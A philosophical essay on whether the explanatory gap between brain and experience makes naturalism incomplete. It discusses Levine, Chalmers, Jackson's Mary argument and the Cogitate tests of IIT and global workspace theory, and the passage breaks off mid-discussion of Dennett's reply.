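# Does the gap between mind and physical causes make naturalism incomplete?

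## What does it mean to call naturalism incomplete?

Naturalism is the view that reality contains only natural things, with natural causes, of the kind science can study. This includes stars, bacteria, brains and economies, but not ghosts, gods or immortal souls. The word got its current use from American debates in the first half of the twentieth century, when philosophers such as John Dewey and Ernest Nagel wanted to bring philosophy closer to science and to study the "human spirit" by scientific means. Most philosophers today would accept naturalism in this loose sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), only a minority are happy to call themselves non-naturalists, so philosophers with strong naturalist commitments define the word more strictly than those with weak ones.

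Critics who call naturalism incomplete usually start from the mind. A toothache feels like something to the person who has it, and philosophers call this felt aspect of mental life experience, or phenomenal consciousness. A thought can be about Lisbon even when the thinker is a thousand miles away. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a technical term that has no special connection to intending. Every experience also has a subject, the one who has it. A human subject, together with a character, memories and a sense of being someone, is a self. Critics argue that no account of causal mechanisms explains these things, or why each of us is the particular self that he or she is.

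### What exists, and how to find out

Naturalists make a claim about what exists and a claim about method. In *Naturalism*, the philosopher Graham Oppy states the first as "Natural reality exhausts causal reality." This means that whatever causes anything is a natural thing and acts through natural properties. Numbers and moral values fall outside this claim if they cause nothing, and naturalists disagree about both. Oppy adds that anything with a mind is either an organism that evolved fairly late in the universe's history or a product of what such organisms do, such as a human institution or an AI system, if either has a mind.

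The claim about method is that we should use well-established science to decide which causes to accept. A naturalist of Oppy's sort accepts the causes it includes and no others, and suspends judgment where the experts still disagree.

One can accept naturalism as a method of inquiry without accepting the metaphysical claim that nature is all there is. The theologian John Haught (2003) does this in *Is Nature Enough?*, where he is willing to push evolutionary explanation as far as it will go but rejects the metaphysical claim. *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) concedes that the method does not logically entail the metaphysics. It argues instead that philosophical naturalism is the only reasonable conclusion, given the method's success, the mass of knowledge it has produced and the lack of any comparable way to investigate the supernatural. This argument is inductive,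 and a critic can accept the entire record of success but object that it comes mostly from the study of things other than conscious experiences, such as the feeling of a toothache.

Cottingham (2022), in *Which naturalism?*, objects to the same inference from another side. Supernatural explanations have failed in physics, he agrees, but it does not follow that the limits of science are the limits of reality. He also points out that Aristotle, the Stoics and Spinoza would have found it nearly self-evident that everything belongs to nature. They had a much richer idea of nature, with purposes or even divinity in it. So the qualification "of the kind science can study" does real work. Drop it, and "natural" comes to mean "real", at which point naturalism is complete by definition and nobody has anything to argue about. (Liberal naturalists, who count meanings and values as parts of nature, loosen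 the qualification without quite dropping it.)

### Physicalism and the printed dots

Physicalism is stricter than naturalism. A physicalist believes that everything is physical, or at least that the physical facts fix all the others. Philosophers usually make "fix" precise using supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first could not differ without some difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes the philosopher David Lewis's shorter definition, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort".

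Lewis's illustration was a picture from a dot-matrix printer. The picture as a whole can be symmetrical or cluttered, or can show a triangle, yet the paper holds only dots and gaps. Printing the same dots in the same places always produces the same triangle, and changing it to a circle requires moving some of the dots.

For a physicalist, the physical facts are like dots, and the facts about minds, animals and law courts are like a triangle the dots form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) makes this precise by defining physicalism as true of our world if and only if every possible world that is a physical duplicate of ours is a duplicate of it in all respects. The facts about minds don't fix the physical facts in turn. Many different arrangements of dots make a triangle, and two creatures with very different brains might both think about the square root of two.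 For this reason, many physicalists don't identify each type of thought with one type of brain state.

Supervenience is too weak to define physicalism. In an example from the philosopher Kit Fine, facts about the set whose only member is Socrates supervene on facts about Socrates, since any world that contains him also contains the set. Yet a set is a completely different sort of thing from a man. A dualist could similarly hold that mental properties are non-physical but that physical properties necessitate them, and so accept supervenience while rejecting physicalism. Some philosophers therefore also require grounding, which means that the mental facts hold in virtue of the physical facts and are explained by them. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, reasonably keeps to supervenience, because practically every version of physicalism implies it and would be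 refuted if supervenience were.

The dot analogy also makes physicalism look a little more plausible than it should. Anyone who knows where the dots are can work out that they form a triangle, but nobody can work out from the positions and charges of the particles in a brain how its owner's toothache feels, or that it feels like anything. This apparent failure is called the explanatory gap. Supervenience might still hold, because the particles might determine the toothache even though people cannot see how.

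Many arguments in these debates also rely on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Quantum mechanics may leave some events without a sufficient cause; for those, the principle becomes that earlier physical conditions fully fix the chances. Suppose a desire for a taxi makes someone's arm go up. If physical causes suffice for the movement, then either the desire is nothing over and above something physical, or every time someone hails a taxi, the movement has two independent causes, each sufficient by itself. Most philosophers find such double causation implausible, so closure gives them a reason to accept physicalism.

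The case for causal closure comes from physics and physiology, and a naturalist need not accept it. Many nineteenth-century scientists believed that there were special mental and vital forces, which obeyed strict laws and could be studied like any other forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on naturalism counts this view as naturalist but not physicalist. If lawful mental forces existed, physicalism would be false, but many naturalists could keep their position.

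### Which physics?

All of this depends on what "physical" means, which raises a problem known as Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, then physicalism is probably false, because hardly anyone believes that today's physics is complete. If it means whatever a finished, future physics will describe, then nobody knows what physicalism amounts to. That future physics might include irreducible minds, in which case physicalism would count as true even though its opponents were right about the mind.

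Whether naturalism counts as incomplete also depends on whether we measure it by current or ideal science. If we use current science, something will be missing until science is finished, whatever the truth about minds, but if we use ideal science, nothing could ever count as missing.

Some physicalists, including Lewis, accept the first option and reply that current physics is good enough for the cases that matter. Lewis thought that scientists understand ordinary matter under mild conditions very well. Galen Strawson, who calls himself "an out-and-out naturalist" in *Real Naturalism*, disagrees. He argues that a living brain is ordinary matter under mild conditions, yet physics and neurophysiology do not let anyone understand how it comes to have experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism gives a different objection. Medieval physicists explained the flight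 of an arrow by "impetus", which does not exist but would have been a physical property if it had. So "physical" cannot simply mean "included in the physics that happens to be true".

*Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) defends physicalism as the thesis that current theories of the mind supervene on current physics. On this thesis, if two rooms each contain a woman who has never seen red, and the rooms match in everything current physics covers, then they also match in everything current mental theories cover. Both the thesis and its denial have definite content. But the thesis concerns only what current theories cover, so someone who thinks every current theory misses the feel of red can accept it and keep that objection.

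Another proposal starts from what physicalists want to exclude, and requires that the basic ingredients of physics, whatever they turn out to be, not be mental. This fails as a strict definition because it rules out by fiat a world whose basic properties are both mental and physical, and such a world does not seem contradictory. It is still the most useful of the replies for the dispute about naturalism and the mind, because critics who allege that something is missing mean that some mental ingredient belongs among the basic ones or lies outside nature altogether, rather than that physics has yet to discover some particle.

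### Why is the pot boiling?

People who ask for an explanation can want quite different things. Haught borrows an example from the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, in which a pot of water is boiling on the stove and someone asks why.

"The water is boiling because I turned the gas on" is a causal explanation, because it cites an earlier event that brought the boiling about. "The water is boiling because its molecules are moving fast enough for some of them to escape the liquid" is a constitutive explanation, because the boiling consists in that motion and is not a later effect of it. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the water is boiling rather than simmering. "I turned the gas on" is true but doesn't answer this question, because the gas would be on either way. The answer has to cite something that makes the difference between the two outcomes,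 such as the flame being high rather than low.

Causal and constitutive explanations are easy to confuse when the subject is the mind. Most physicalists think that a toothache consists in what the brain is doing, or exists in virtue of it, not that the brain produces it the way a stove heats a pot. They therefore owe a constitutive explanation, but critics often object that no causal mechanism explains experience, and naturalists often answer with more mechanisms. The question of why I am this person and not someone else is contrastive. A complete history of how one human being came to exist might explain that human being without explaining the contrast, if there is a real contrast to explain.

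Haught uses the pot to make a different point. Asked why it is boiling, one could also answer "because I want tea". He observes that this answer does not compete with the one about molecules, and suggests that God's purposes might stand to nature in the same way. He is right that the two answers are compatible, and naturalists can accept this. The example gives less support to his suggestion about God, because a naturalist counts both the person and the wish for tea as part of nature. Several levels of explanation can be compatible without any of them referring to something outside nature.

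### Three senses of "incomplete"

A worldview can be incomplete in at least three senses, and the charge against naturalism is much more serious in the last of them.

- (a) An explanation exists, but nobody has found it yet.
- (b) Nobody can find an explanation, though nothing is missing from the inventory of what exists.
- (c) Something real is missing from the inventory.

Every science is ordinarily incomplete in sense (a), just as a doctor may not yet have traced the cause of a rash. In sense (b), either there is an explanation that human minds cannot grasp, or there is no explanation and the fact is what philosophers call a brute fact. Existence itself is a good example of something that may lack the kind of explanation requested. Oppy argues that nothing can cause the whole of causal reality, because any cause would already be part of it. If he is right, the question about its cause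 has no answer, and the lack of one does not mean that an object is missing.

The physics of Descartes's followers illustrates sense (c). They took matter to be only extension, stuff with size and shape. Motion did not follow from size and shape, so they concluded that God had to supply it. According to Cottingham, later physicists came to treat matter as inherently energetic and no longer needed God to explain its motion. The Cartesian inventory had lacked something, but the missing thing turned out to be natural.

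So it matters whose inventory one has in mind. Strawson thinks that experience certainly exists, that it is wholly physical, and that physics does not describe its nature. On his view, the inventory of physics is incomplete in sense (c), but naturalism is complete. List draws a related distinction between a gap in our understanding and a gap in the world itself. Physicalists can accept the first, which is incompleteness in sense (a) or (b), and deny the second.

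Many philosophers seem to be in that position. In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who work in English to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results. Its figure for each answer counts everyone who accepted that answer or leaned toward it.

| Question | Yes, or the naturalist side | No, or the other side | Other |
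|---|---|---|---|
| Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism? | 51.9% | 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Metaphilosophy: naturalism or non-naturalism? | 50.2% | 31.1% | 19.1% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | 62.4% | 29.8% | 7.9% |

The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. More than three fifths of those who answered the question about it think there is such a problem, and more than half of those who answered the question about mind are physicalists. Fewer people answered the hard problem question, but unless they were a very unusual sample, a fair number of philosophers must hold both views. The question in the naturalism row came under the heading of the nature of philosophy, so some respondents may have taken it to be about method rather than what exists. Still, answers to it correlated quite strongly (0.62) with answers about physicalism.

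On the other two features of the mind, 34.7% favored causal or teleological accounts of intentionality, more than favored any rival account, and only 14.9% favored the view that personal identity involves a further fact beyond facts about bodies and psychology. Teleological accounts explain intentionality by appeal to biological function.

Opinion has moved less than it first appears. At comparable departments, support for physicalism rose from 56.5% in 2009 to 57.4% in 2020. Support for naturalism fell from 49.8% to 43.2%, but support for non-naturalism also fell, from 25.9% to 22.7%. The "other" category grew, but in this comparison it includes people who skipped the question.

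In more recent surveys, the public leans the opposite way. In the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study of US adults, 86% said that people have a soul or spirit in addition to a body, and about eight in ten believed in something spiritual beyond the natural world. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), laypeople answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical, but their judgments about consciousness were mixed, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul tended toward the non-physical answers. None of this is evidence about what minds are. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat even the philosophers' answers as a guide to the truth, since it is unclear whether philosophy converges on it.

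### The argument in steps

The case against naturalism can be stated as a short argument, followed by two moves that its supporters and opponents usually make.

1. Minds have experience, intentionality and selfhood.
2. Causal mechanisms do not explain these things.
3. A complete worldview would explain them.
4. So naturalism is incomplete.
5. Critics add that the lack of evidence for anything beyond nature does not show that nothing beyond it exists.
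6. Naturalists answer that genes and local conditions fix which selves come to exist, and ask their critics for a causal account that does as well.

Step 1 looks safe, although a few philosophers deny that some of our ordinary mental categories pick out anything real. The doubtful item is selfhood. Everyone agrees that there are people with characters and memories, but it is far less clear whether "I am this person" states a fact beyond all the facts about that person. The puzzle of why I am this person and not someone else tests whether there is such a further fact.

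The argument depends mostly on step 2, which has to be assessed separately for experience, intentionality and selfhood. Does a full account of the brain really leave experience out, or does it only seem to? Can causes alone make a thought be about something? Do genes and circumstances settle which self comes to exist, and what have researchers found out about how a self forms? A naturalist explanation could succeed for one of these and fail for another. Step 2 also mentions only causal mechanisms, but naturalists offer constitutive explanations too, so a critic has to show that both kinds fail.

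The inference to step 4 depends on what step 2 means. If step 2 means that nobody has explained experience so far, the argument establishes incompleteness only in sense (a), which any naturalist can concede. If it means that nobody ever could, the argument establishes incompleteness in sense (b). To establish (c), a critic needs a further premise, that a gap in explanation reveals a gap in what exists. Whether anything supports that premise is a separate question, and physicalists consider it the decisive one.

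Oppy says that his four defining claims (about causes, method, minds and the absence of anything divine) fall far short of a theory of everything. On his account, naturalism limits which theories are acceptable but is not itself a complete theory. Haught is arguing against a more ambitious naturalist, who claims that natural causes can in principle fully account for every event. The standard in step 3 is a challenge to this ambitious version. It also applies to theism, dualism and every other rival, and a comparison might find that they explain no more than naturalism does.

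Step 5 depends on when missing evidence counts as evidence of absence, which varies with how likely we would be to find evidence if the thing existed. Under Step 6, anyone who believes in non-physical selves must explain what ties each self to one particular body. This demand is reasonable, but it assumes that genes and local conditions determine which self comes to exist, not just which organism does.

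## Why does a full account of the brain seem to leave experience out?

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing each other, and nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain today would see ions crossing membranes instead of parts pushing each other, but would have much the same trouble finding anything that explained a perception.

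Leibniz's mill doesn't prove much on its own. Someone walking through an enlarged computer playing chess would see only switches opening and closing, yet an engineer who knew how the switches worked together could explain every move. Perhaps Leibniz's visitor finds no perception in the mill because he doesn't know what to look for.

Thomas Nagel's 1974 example of the bat suggests that knowing what to look for might not help. Bats find their way by echolocation, and a zoologist could learn everything about a bat's ears and auditory cortex without knowing what it is like to be the bat. An experience belongs to one point of view, whereas anyone can grasp an objective description. In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, Love (2026) argues that the gap is permanent because science owes its power to leaving out the observer's perspective. Love concludes that a science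 of how things feel is as misguided as a science of the meaning of life.

Love proposes spotting the mistake by replacing "consciousness" in a scientific claim with "the Meaning of Life" and checking whether the result is absurd. But this test also rules out good science. "The Meaning of Life fades under anesthesia" is absurd, yet Love considers research on how experience breaks down under anesthesia worth pursuing. The inference from the bat is also flawed, because people may be able to explain the bat's experience even if they can't share it. Understanding sunburn doesn't give a doctor sunburn, and we shouldn't expect understanding sonar to give a zoologist sonar experiences.

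### Heat and pain

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, gave an argument about explanation itself and coined the phrase "explanatory gap" for its conclusion. He compared two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibers.

C-fibers are nerve fibers that carry pain signals. Philosophers use their firing as a placeholder for whatever physical state really goes with pain.

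The comparison comes from Saul Kripke, who held that identity statements like these are true in every possible world if they are true at all. Yet both seem as if they could have been false. Kripke could explain away this impression for heat. People who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes the mercury rise in thermometers. But if people imagine something that feels exactly like pain, without any C-fibers, they are imagining pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibers.

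Levine thought this went too far. A physicalist can insist that pain is necessarily C-fiber firing, even if people seem able to imagine one without the other. Levine was interested in why we can so easily imagine pain without C-fiber firing, when we can't imagine heat without the motion of molecules.

His answer starts from what people meant by "heat" before they knew what it was. They meant whatever makes things feel warm, expands the mercury in a thermometer and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do all of this. Since the ordinary notion of heat included only this causal role, nothing about heat is left to explain.

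Pain has a causal role too. Skin damage causes it, and it makes people pull away and avoid the same thing in future. C-fibers can explain this role. A pin excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibers, which set off the avoidance. But the ordinary notion of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fiber firing makes it fit that feeling better than any other. Identifying pain with C-fiber firing therefore leaves the way pain feels unexplained.

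Levine accepts that the motion of molecules doesn't explain the feeling of warmth, but he points out that this feeling is a state of a mind, so explaining it is the original problem again. Scientists could explain heat completely because they treated the feeling of warmth as a state of the person rather than a property of the stove. They can't set the feeling of pain aside in this way, because it is already in the person.

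Levine's other example is color. The physical accounts of seeing a ripe apple and seeing a cucumber each describe wavelengths, receptors in the retina and the processing that follows. It seems just as easy to imagine the way apples look going with the cucumber account as with the apple account, so the apple account doesn't explain why apples look the way they do rather than the way cucumbers do.

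Many physicalists are functionalists, who identify pain with a role that many different materials could play, much as different computers can run the same program. Levine argues that the gap reappears, because one can still ask why a state with that role should feel like pain. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the entire nation of China arranged to satisfy a complete functional description of pain, but it is doubtful that this system would feel pain.

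### Why not stop at a brute fact?

Explanations have to end somewhere. The laws of gravity explain why things fall, but Levine had heard that no basic law yields the value of G, the constant that sets gravity's strength. Nobody thinks this makes falling bodies mysterious. Perhaps the link between C-fibers and pain can be treated the same way, as a fact with no further explanation.

Levine admits that he has no theory of when a demand for further explanation is appropriate, but he has a reason for treating the two cases differently. The constant belongs to the basic level of physics, while consciousness appears only in highly organized systems. Physicalists expect what happens in such systems to be explained by smaller parts and simpler processes, as digestion is, so they should not expect a brute fact to appear for the first time in brains.

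This is a good reply to a physicalist, but it doesn't work against every naturalist. Someone could hold that basic laws of nature connect brain states with experiences, and that science can discover these laws even though nobody can derive them from physics. That person would be a naturalist but not a physicalist, like the nineteenth-century scientists who believed in lawful mental forces.

The gap also makes it hard to tell whether creatures unlike us feel pain. Suppose we meet aliens who wince, complain and avoid injury as we do, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic. When they are injured, D-valves open. If pain is the firing of C-fibers, these aliens feel no pain, but if pain is either the firing of C-fibers or the opening of D-valves, they do. The evidence from human beings fits both hypotheses equally well. If we knew what makes the firing of C-fibers painful, we could check whether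 the opening of D-valves has the same property. Without that knowledge, Levine says, it is hard to see what evidence could decide the matter. Love makes the same point about AI systems, and thinks that science can neither establish nor rule out that they are conscious.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a rule to exclude "C-fibers or D-valves" as a candidate for human pain. Under this rule, only the state that actually causes pain's effects in human beings can be human pain, and that state is the firing of C-fibers. Levine replied that this assumes pain's causal role explains how it feels, which is the point in dispute.

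None of this shows that physicalism is false, and Levine did not claim that it did. The one way he saw for a physicalist to escape the problem was to deny or dissolve the intuition that there is a feeling left to explain, and he thought few would go that far. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since moved toward strong emergentism, the view that experience arises from physical organization but that nobody could derive it from the physical facts, even in principle.

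### Easy problems and the hard problem

In the mid-1990s David Chalmers gave the gap a more general form. He used the term "easy problems" of consciousness for explaining how people pay attention, combine information, control their behavior, and report their mental states, and how being awake differs from being asleep. These problems are easy only by comparison, and may take many decades to solve. But each concerns a function, something the brain does, and scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that carries it out. Explaining these functions still leaves the hard problem of why any of them comes with experience.

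People who expect science to explain consciousness often compare it with life. Many educated people once doubted that chemistry could account for living things, and biochemistry proved them wrong. Chalmers replies that those doubts were about functions. People could not see how matter could reproduce, grow or repair itself, and once biologists had explained how, nothing remained to be explained. With experience, many people can imagine having every function explained and still wanting to know why an injury hurts. The history of biology is therefore a good reason to expect solutions to the easy problems, but only weak evidence that the hard problem will be solved.

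Behind the division is a claim about what physical accounts can deliver:

1. Physical accounts describe only structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged, how they relate to one another and how they change.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, one can derive only more facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about experience are not just facts about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can derive the facts about experience from a physical account.

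Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington made the first point in the 1920s. Physics describes how an electron's charge makes it attract and repel other particles, but not what charge is apart from that. The next step also looks fairly safe. The boiling of water follows from the motion of its molecules because boiling is itself a kind of molecular motion.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which opponents can reject in two ways. They can say that people are mistaken in thinking that experience has any quality beyond what the brain does, a view called illusionism. Or they can accept that the quality is real and argue that it is a kind of structure, which gives scientists something to test.

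### The Cogitate experiment

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded and gave him the wine in 2023. By then both men belonged to the Cogitate Consortium, which was comparing two leading theories of consciousness.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness is a system's power to affect itself as a whole. A quantity called phi measures how far that power exceeds what the parts have separately. For anatomical reasons, IIT's proponents expect the physical basis of consciousness to lie mainly toward the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. GNWT's proponents expect a sudden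 burst of activity, called ignition, and a central role for the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead.

The consortium ran an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome. Neutral teams tested 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

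All participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. The images faced in different directions and appeared for half a second, one second or a second and a half. Participants had to watch for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so half the images in any block were irrelevant to the task. This helped the researchers separate the brain activity involved in seeing an image from that involved in responding to it.

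| Question | IIT: prediction and result | GNWT: prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex. Passed for both category and orientation. | In prefrontal cortex too. Passed for category, but orientation was absent or barely above chance. |
| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. Passed for category, but information about orientation faded. | Prefrontal ignition when the image appears and again when it goes. The second ignition failed to appear. |
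| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back stay in synchrony throughout. Failed, since the synchrony was brief. | Prefrontal cortex synchronizes briefly with areas that respond to faces or objects. Failed on the agreed measure, though an exploratory one fitted. |

GNWT did worst on the second question. Its supporters think the prefrontal cortex registers a face in one burst of activity when it appears, and registers the change in another burst when it disappears. In between, the brain stores the information silently, so the prefrontal cortex doesn't have to stay active. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed this pattern. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers found responses to the disappearance elsewhere in the brain, and strong prefrontal responses when the same images appeared.

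IIT's worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony. This is somewhat less damaging because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the test. IIT's supporters also suggested afterward that they might have predicted the wrong frequency. But IIT's success on the second question was weak, since only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the image lasted.

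The design limits what these results can show about the explanatory gap. Participants consciously saw every image, so the researchers could check whether a proposed mechanism was needed for seeing, but could not compare seeing with not seeing. They also tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core, so a theorist can keep that core and change the location.

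Researchers drew pessimistic conclusions. For thirty years people had complained that nobody tested theories of consciousness. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), "The complaint has been answered, and the answer was worse." *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that there are more than two dozen theories, that a project like Cogitate takes years to compare a few of them, and that theorists normally revise a theory after a bad result instead of dropping it. In 2023, many experts signed an open letter arguing that IIT does not qualify as science, according to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen have since argued in the journal *Neuron* that no grand theory of consciousness has proved useful. Their working title was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit", according to Highfield (2026)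 in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*.

### Newer tests

Many of the Cogitate researchers have also run an experiment that does compare seeing with not seeing. In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) had people play an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. Players often missed them. In a third of the trials, the researchers paused the game half a second after the image appeared and asked whether the player had seen something. They trained a computer program to tell seen from unseen trials by their brain activity, then used it to label the other trials, in which they hadn't asked the player.

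When players had seen the image, an electrical signal appeared about 220 to 270 milliseconds after it, followed by another set of signals from about 320 to 550 milliseconds. Both appeared even when nobody asked players about the image. A later wave called the P3b, which some researchers had taken for a mark of consciousness, appeared only when players were asked. So the P3b probably has more to do with reporting an experience than with having one. This is progress on an easy problem, though it depends on how accurately a program labeled the trials without a question.

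Other groups have published their designs before their results. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice. The INTREPID consortium is comparing IIT with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe an experiment on one of these, active inference. Its supporters say that what we consciously see can change only when we actively look or attend.

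The experiment uses an illusion in which a stationary spot vanishes from awareness while a pattern moves around it. In one condition, people move their eyes to where the spot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to produce the same image on the retina. If active inference is right, the spot should reappear sooner for people who move their eyes. The team was still collecting data when it published the design.

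Even if one theory clearly won, it might not be a theory of experience in the sense that interested Levine. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of current theories, finds that none explains consciousness completely and that they try to explain different things. Some are about how experience feels, while others are about which information a person can use and report.

### Matching the structure of experience

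A more direct attack on the gap starts from the structure of experience. Orange looks more like red than like blue. Researchers can ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of colors and then arrange the colors in a "quality space", where similar ones lie close together. If patterns of activity in the visual cortex have the same arrangement, the link between the brain and color experience begins to look less arbitrary than Levine's R and G made it seem.

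Similarity ratings record how much colors differ from one another, but not how each color looks. Suppose someone rates the difference between red and orange as 2, between orange and yellow as 2, and between red and yellow as 4. A second person, to whom red things look the way yellow things look to the first and vice versa, would give the same ratings. Human color space is asymmetric, so a large enough set of ratings might well reveal a simple swap. But three towns can also be 2, 2 and 4 miles apart, and those distances don't make the towns look like anything to anyone.

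Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) accept the limit in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* They say that matching relations are necessary for two experiences to be the same but are not direct evidence that they are. Some researchers hope to do better with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem that all of a mathematical object's relations to other objects together characterize it, though only up to isomorphism. This means that mathematicians treat two objects as interchangeable when all their relations match. But a theorem can't settle the question at issue, which is whether two experiences with matching relations must feel alike.

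Hendren and colleagues, who work on IIT, think we should start with the structure inside a single experience. Their slogan is "all quality is structure", which denies step 3 in Chalmers's argument. They first use introspection to identify properties that every experience has, then translate these into requirements on physical systems, stated in terms of causes and effects. A system that meets the requirements has a structure of causal powers, and IIT's central conjecture is that this structure fully accounts for the experience.

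IIT's proponents have worked out the example of felt space in most detail. The visual field feels extended. Any patch of it lies inside larger patches, overlaps others and borders on still others. Proponents argue that a grid of neurons, each connected to its neighbors, has causes and effects that fit together in the same way. Parts of the visual cortex are wired like this. If the proponents are right, they can answer a contrastive question that sounds like Levine's, which is why this brain activity feels spread out rather than like a smell.

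IIT also makes an odd prediction about the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves each eye. Less of the visual cortex corresponds to that region, so *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) explains that, if IIT is right, people may experience less space there. The researchers plan to ask people to judge the distance between dots on either side of the blind spot, the size of circles around it and the curve of objects' paths near it. Supporters of active inference expect these judgments to be less precise but not skewed. Earlier studies of the blind spot found little or no distortion, which counts slightly against IIT, though they tested a different hypothesis.

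Color is harder for IIT. People can notice parts and relations within the visual field, but red seems to have none. Hendren and colleagues admit that such qualities are notoriously difficult to break down by introspection, but they hope that similarity ratings will help. So the method is currently least useful for the kind of case that Levine chose.

### Would a perfect match be enough?

Critics argue that even if every relation within an experience matched a relation in the brain, this would still leave a brute identity, a claim that two things are one and the same with no account of why. Physicalists sometimes answer that identities never need explaining. Nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, but people can see how one man could have done everything associated with both names, just as they can see how moving molecules could do everything that heat does. They can't see how pain could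 be identical to something in the brain, even if it is.

Hendren and colleagues think that any explanation that starts from physics will run into this problem, and that IIT escapes it by starting from experience. This isn't convincing. Identifying heat with moving molecules explains so much because we can work out what heat does from what the molecules do, and that would be true whichever one scientists had studied first. In IIT, the step from causal structure to experience is still a conjecture. As with C-fibers, one can still ask why a system with that causal structure should feel like anything.

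There is also no independent way to check the conjecture in the cases that matter most. Love mentions that a suitably connected power grid could have more phi than a human brain. A power grid can't report whether it feels anything, so determining whether it is conscious raises the same problem as the hydraulic aliens. Physicalists have another reason to be wary of IIT. Hendren and colleagues hold that experience comes first in what exists as well as in what we know, so the success of IIT would not obviously vindicate physicalism.

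### What would be left

If all this research succeeded, neuroscientists could tell from a scan whether a person is conscious and what they are experiencing. They could explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue, why the visual field feels extended, and why an injured person cries out and says that it hurts. They could even explain why people say that science leaves something out.

A full account of the brain would still not explain why any brain state feels like something to the person who has it. If there is more to red than its relations to other experiences, the account would not explain why red looks the way it does either. Because chemistry, wiring and function occur together in human brains, studies of humans alone might never show which of these an alien would need to feel pain.

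## Does a gap in explanation show that something non-physical exists?

A dualist needs to show that pain really could exist without C-fibers. People can imagine this, but Levine (1993) pointed out in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that showing it is possible takes another argument. Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have offered the best-known arguments for concluding, from what people can't know or explain, that something non-physical exists.

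### Fred and Mary

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) begins with an imaginary man, Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles. If somebody shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he sorts them into the same piles once the blindfold is off. Fred sees two colors where other people see only red, and to him they are as different as yellow and blue. Scientists could learn everything about his eyes and brain without finding out what the extra color looks like. If surgeons could then give everyone eyes like Fred's, people would be eager to find out what it looks like, which would make no sense if they already knew everything about his experience.

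Jackson then made the same point with familiar colors. Mary is a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about color vision. Then she is let out and sees red for the first time.

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about color vision.
2. When she sees red, she learns something about what seeing red is like.
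3. So some information is not physical information, and physicalism is false.

Jackson thought that physicalism left out a property of Fred's experience itself. He wasn't complaining that nobody else can be Fred. Physicalists can accept as readily as anyone that only Fred can know "I am the one seeing this".

More than a thousand published papers discuss what Mary did or didn't know, according to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine. Physicalists have mostly given one of three replies.

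Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He said she would notice at once if her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, because she would know exactly which reactions blue and yellow things produce in her. But this shows only that Mary could work out which color she was seeing. She might still not have known beforehand how it would look.

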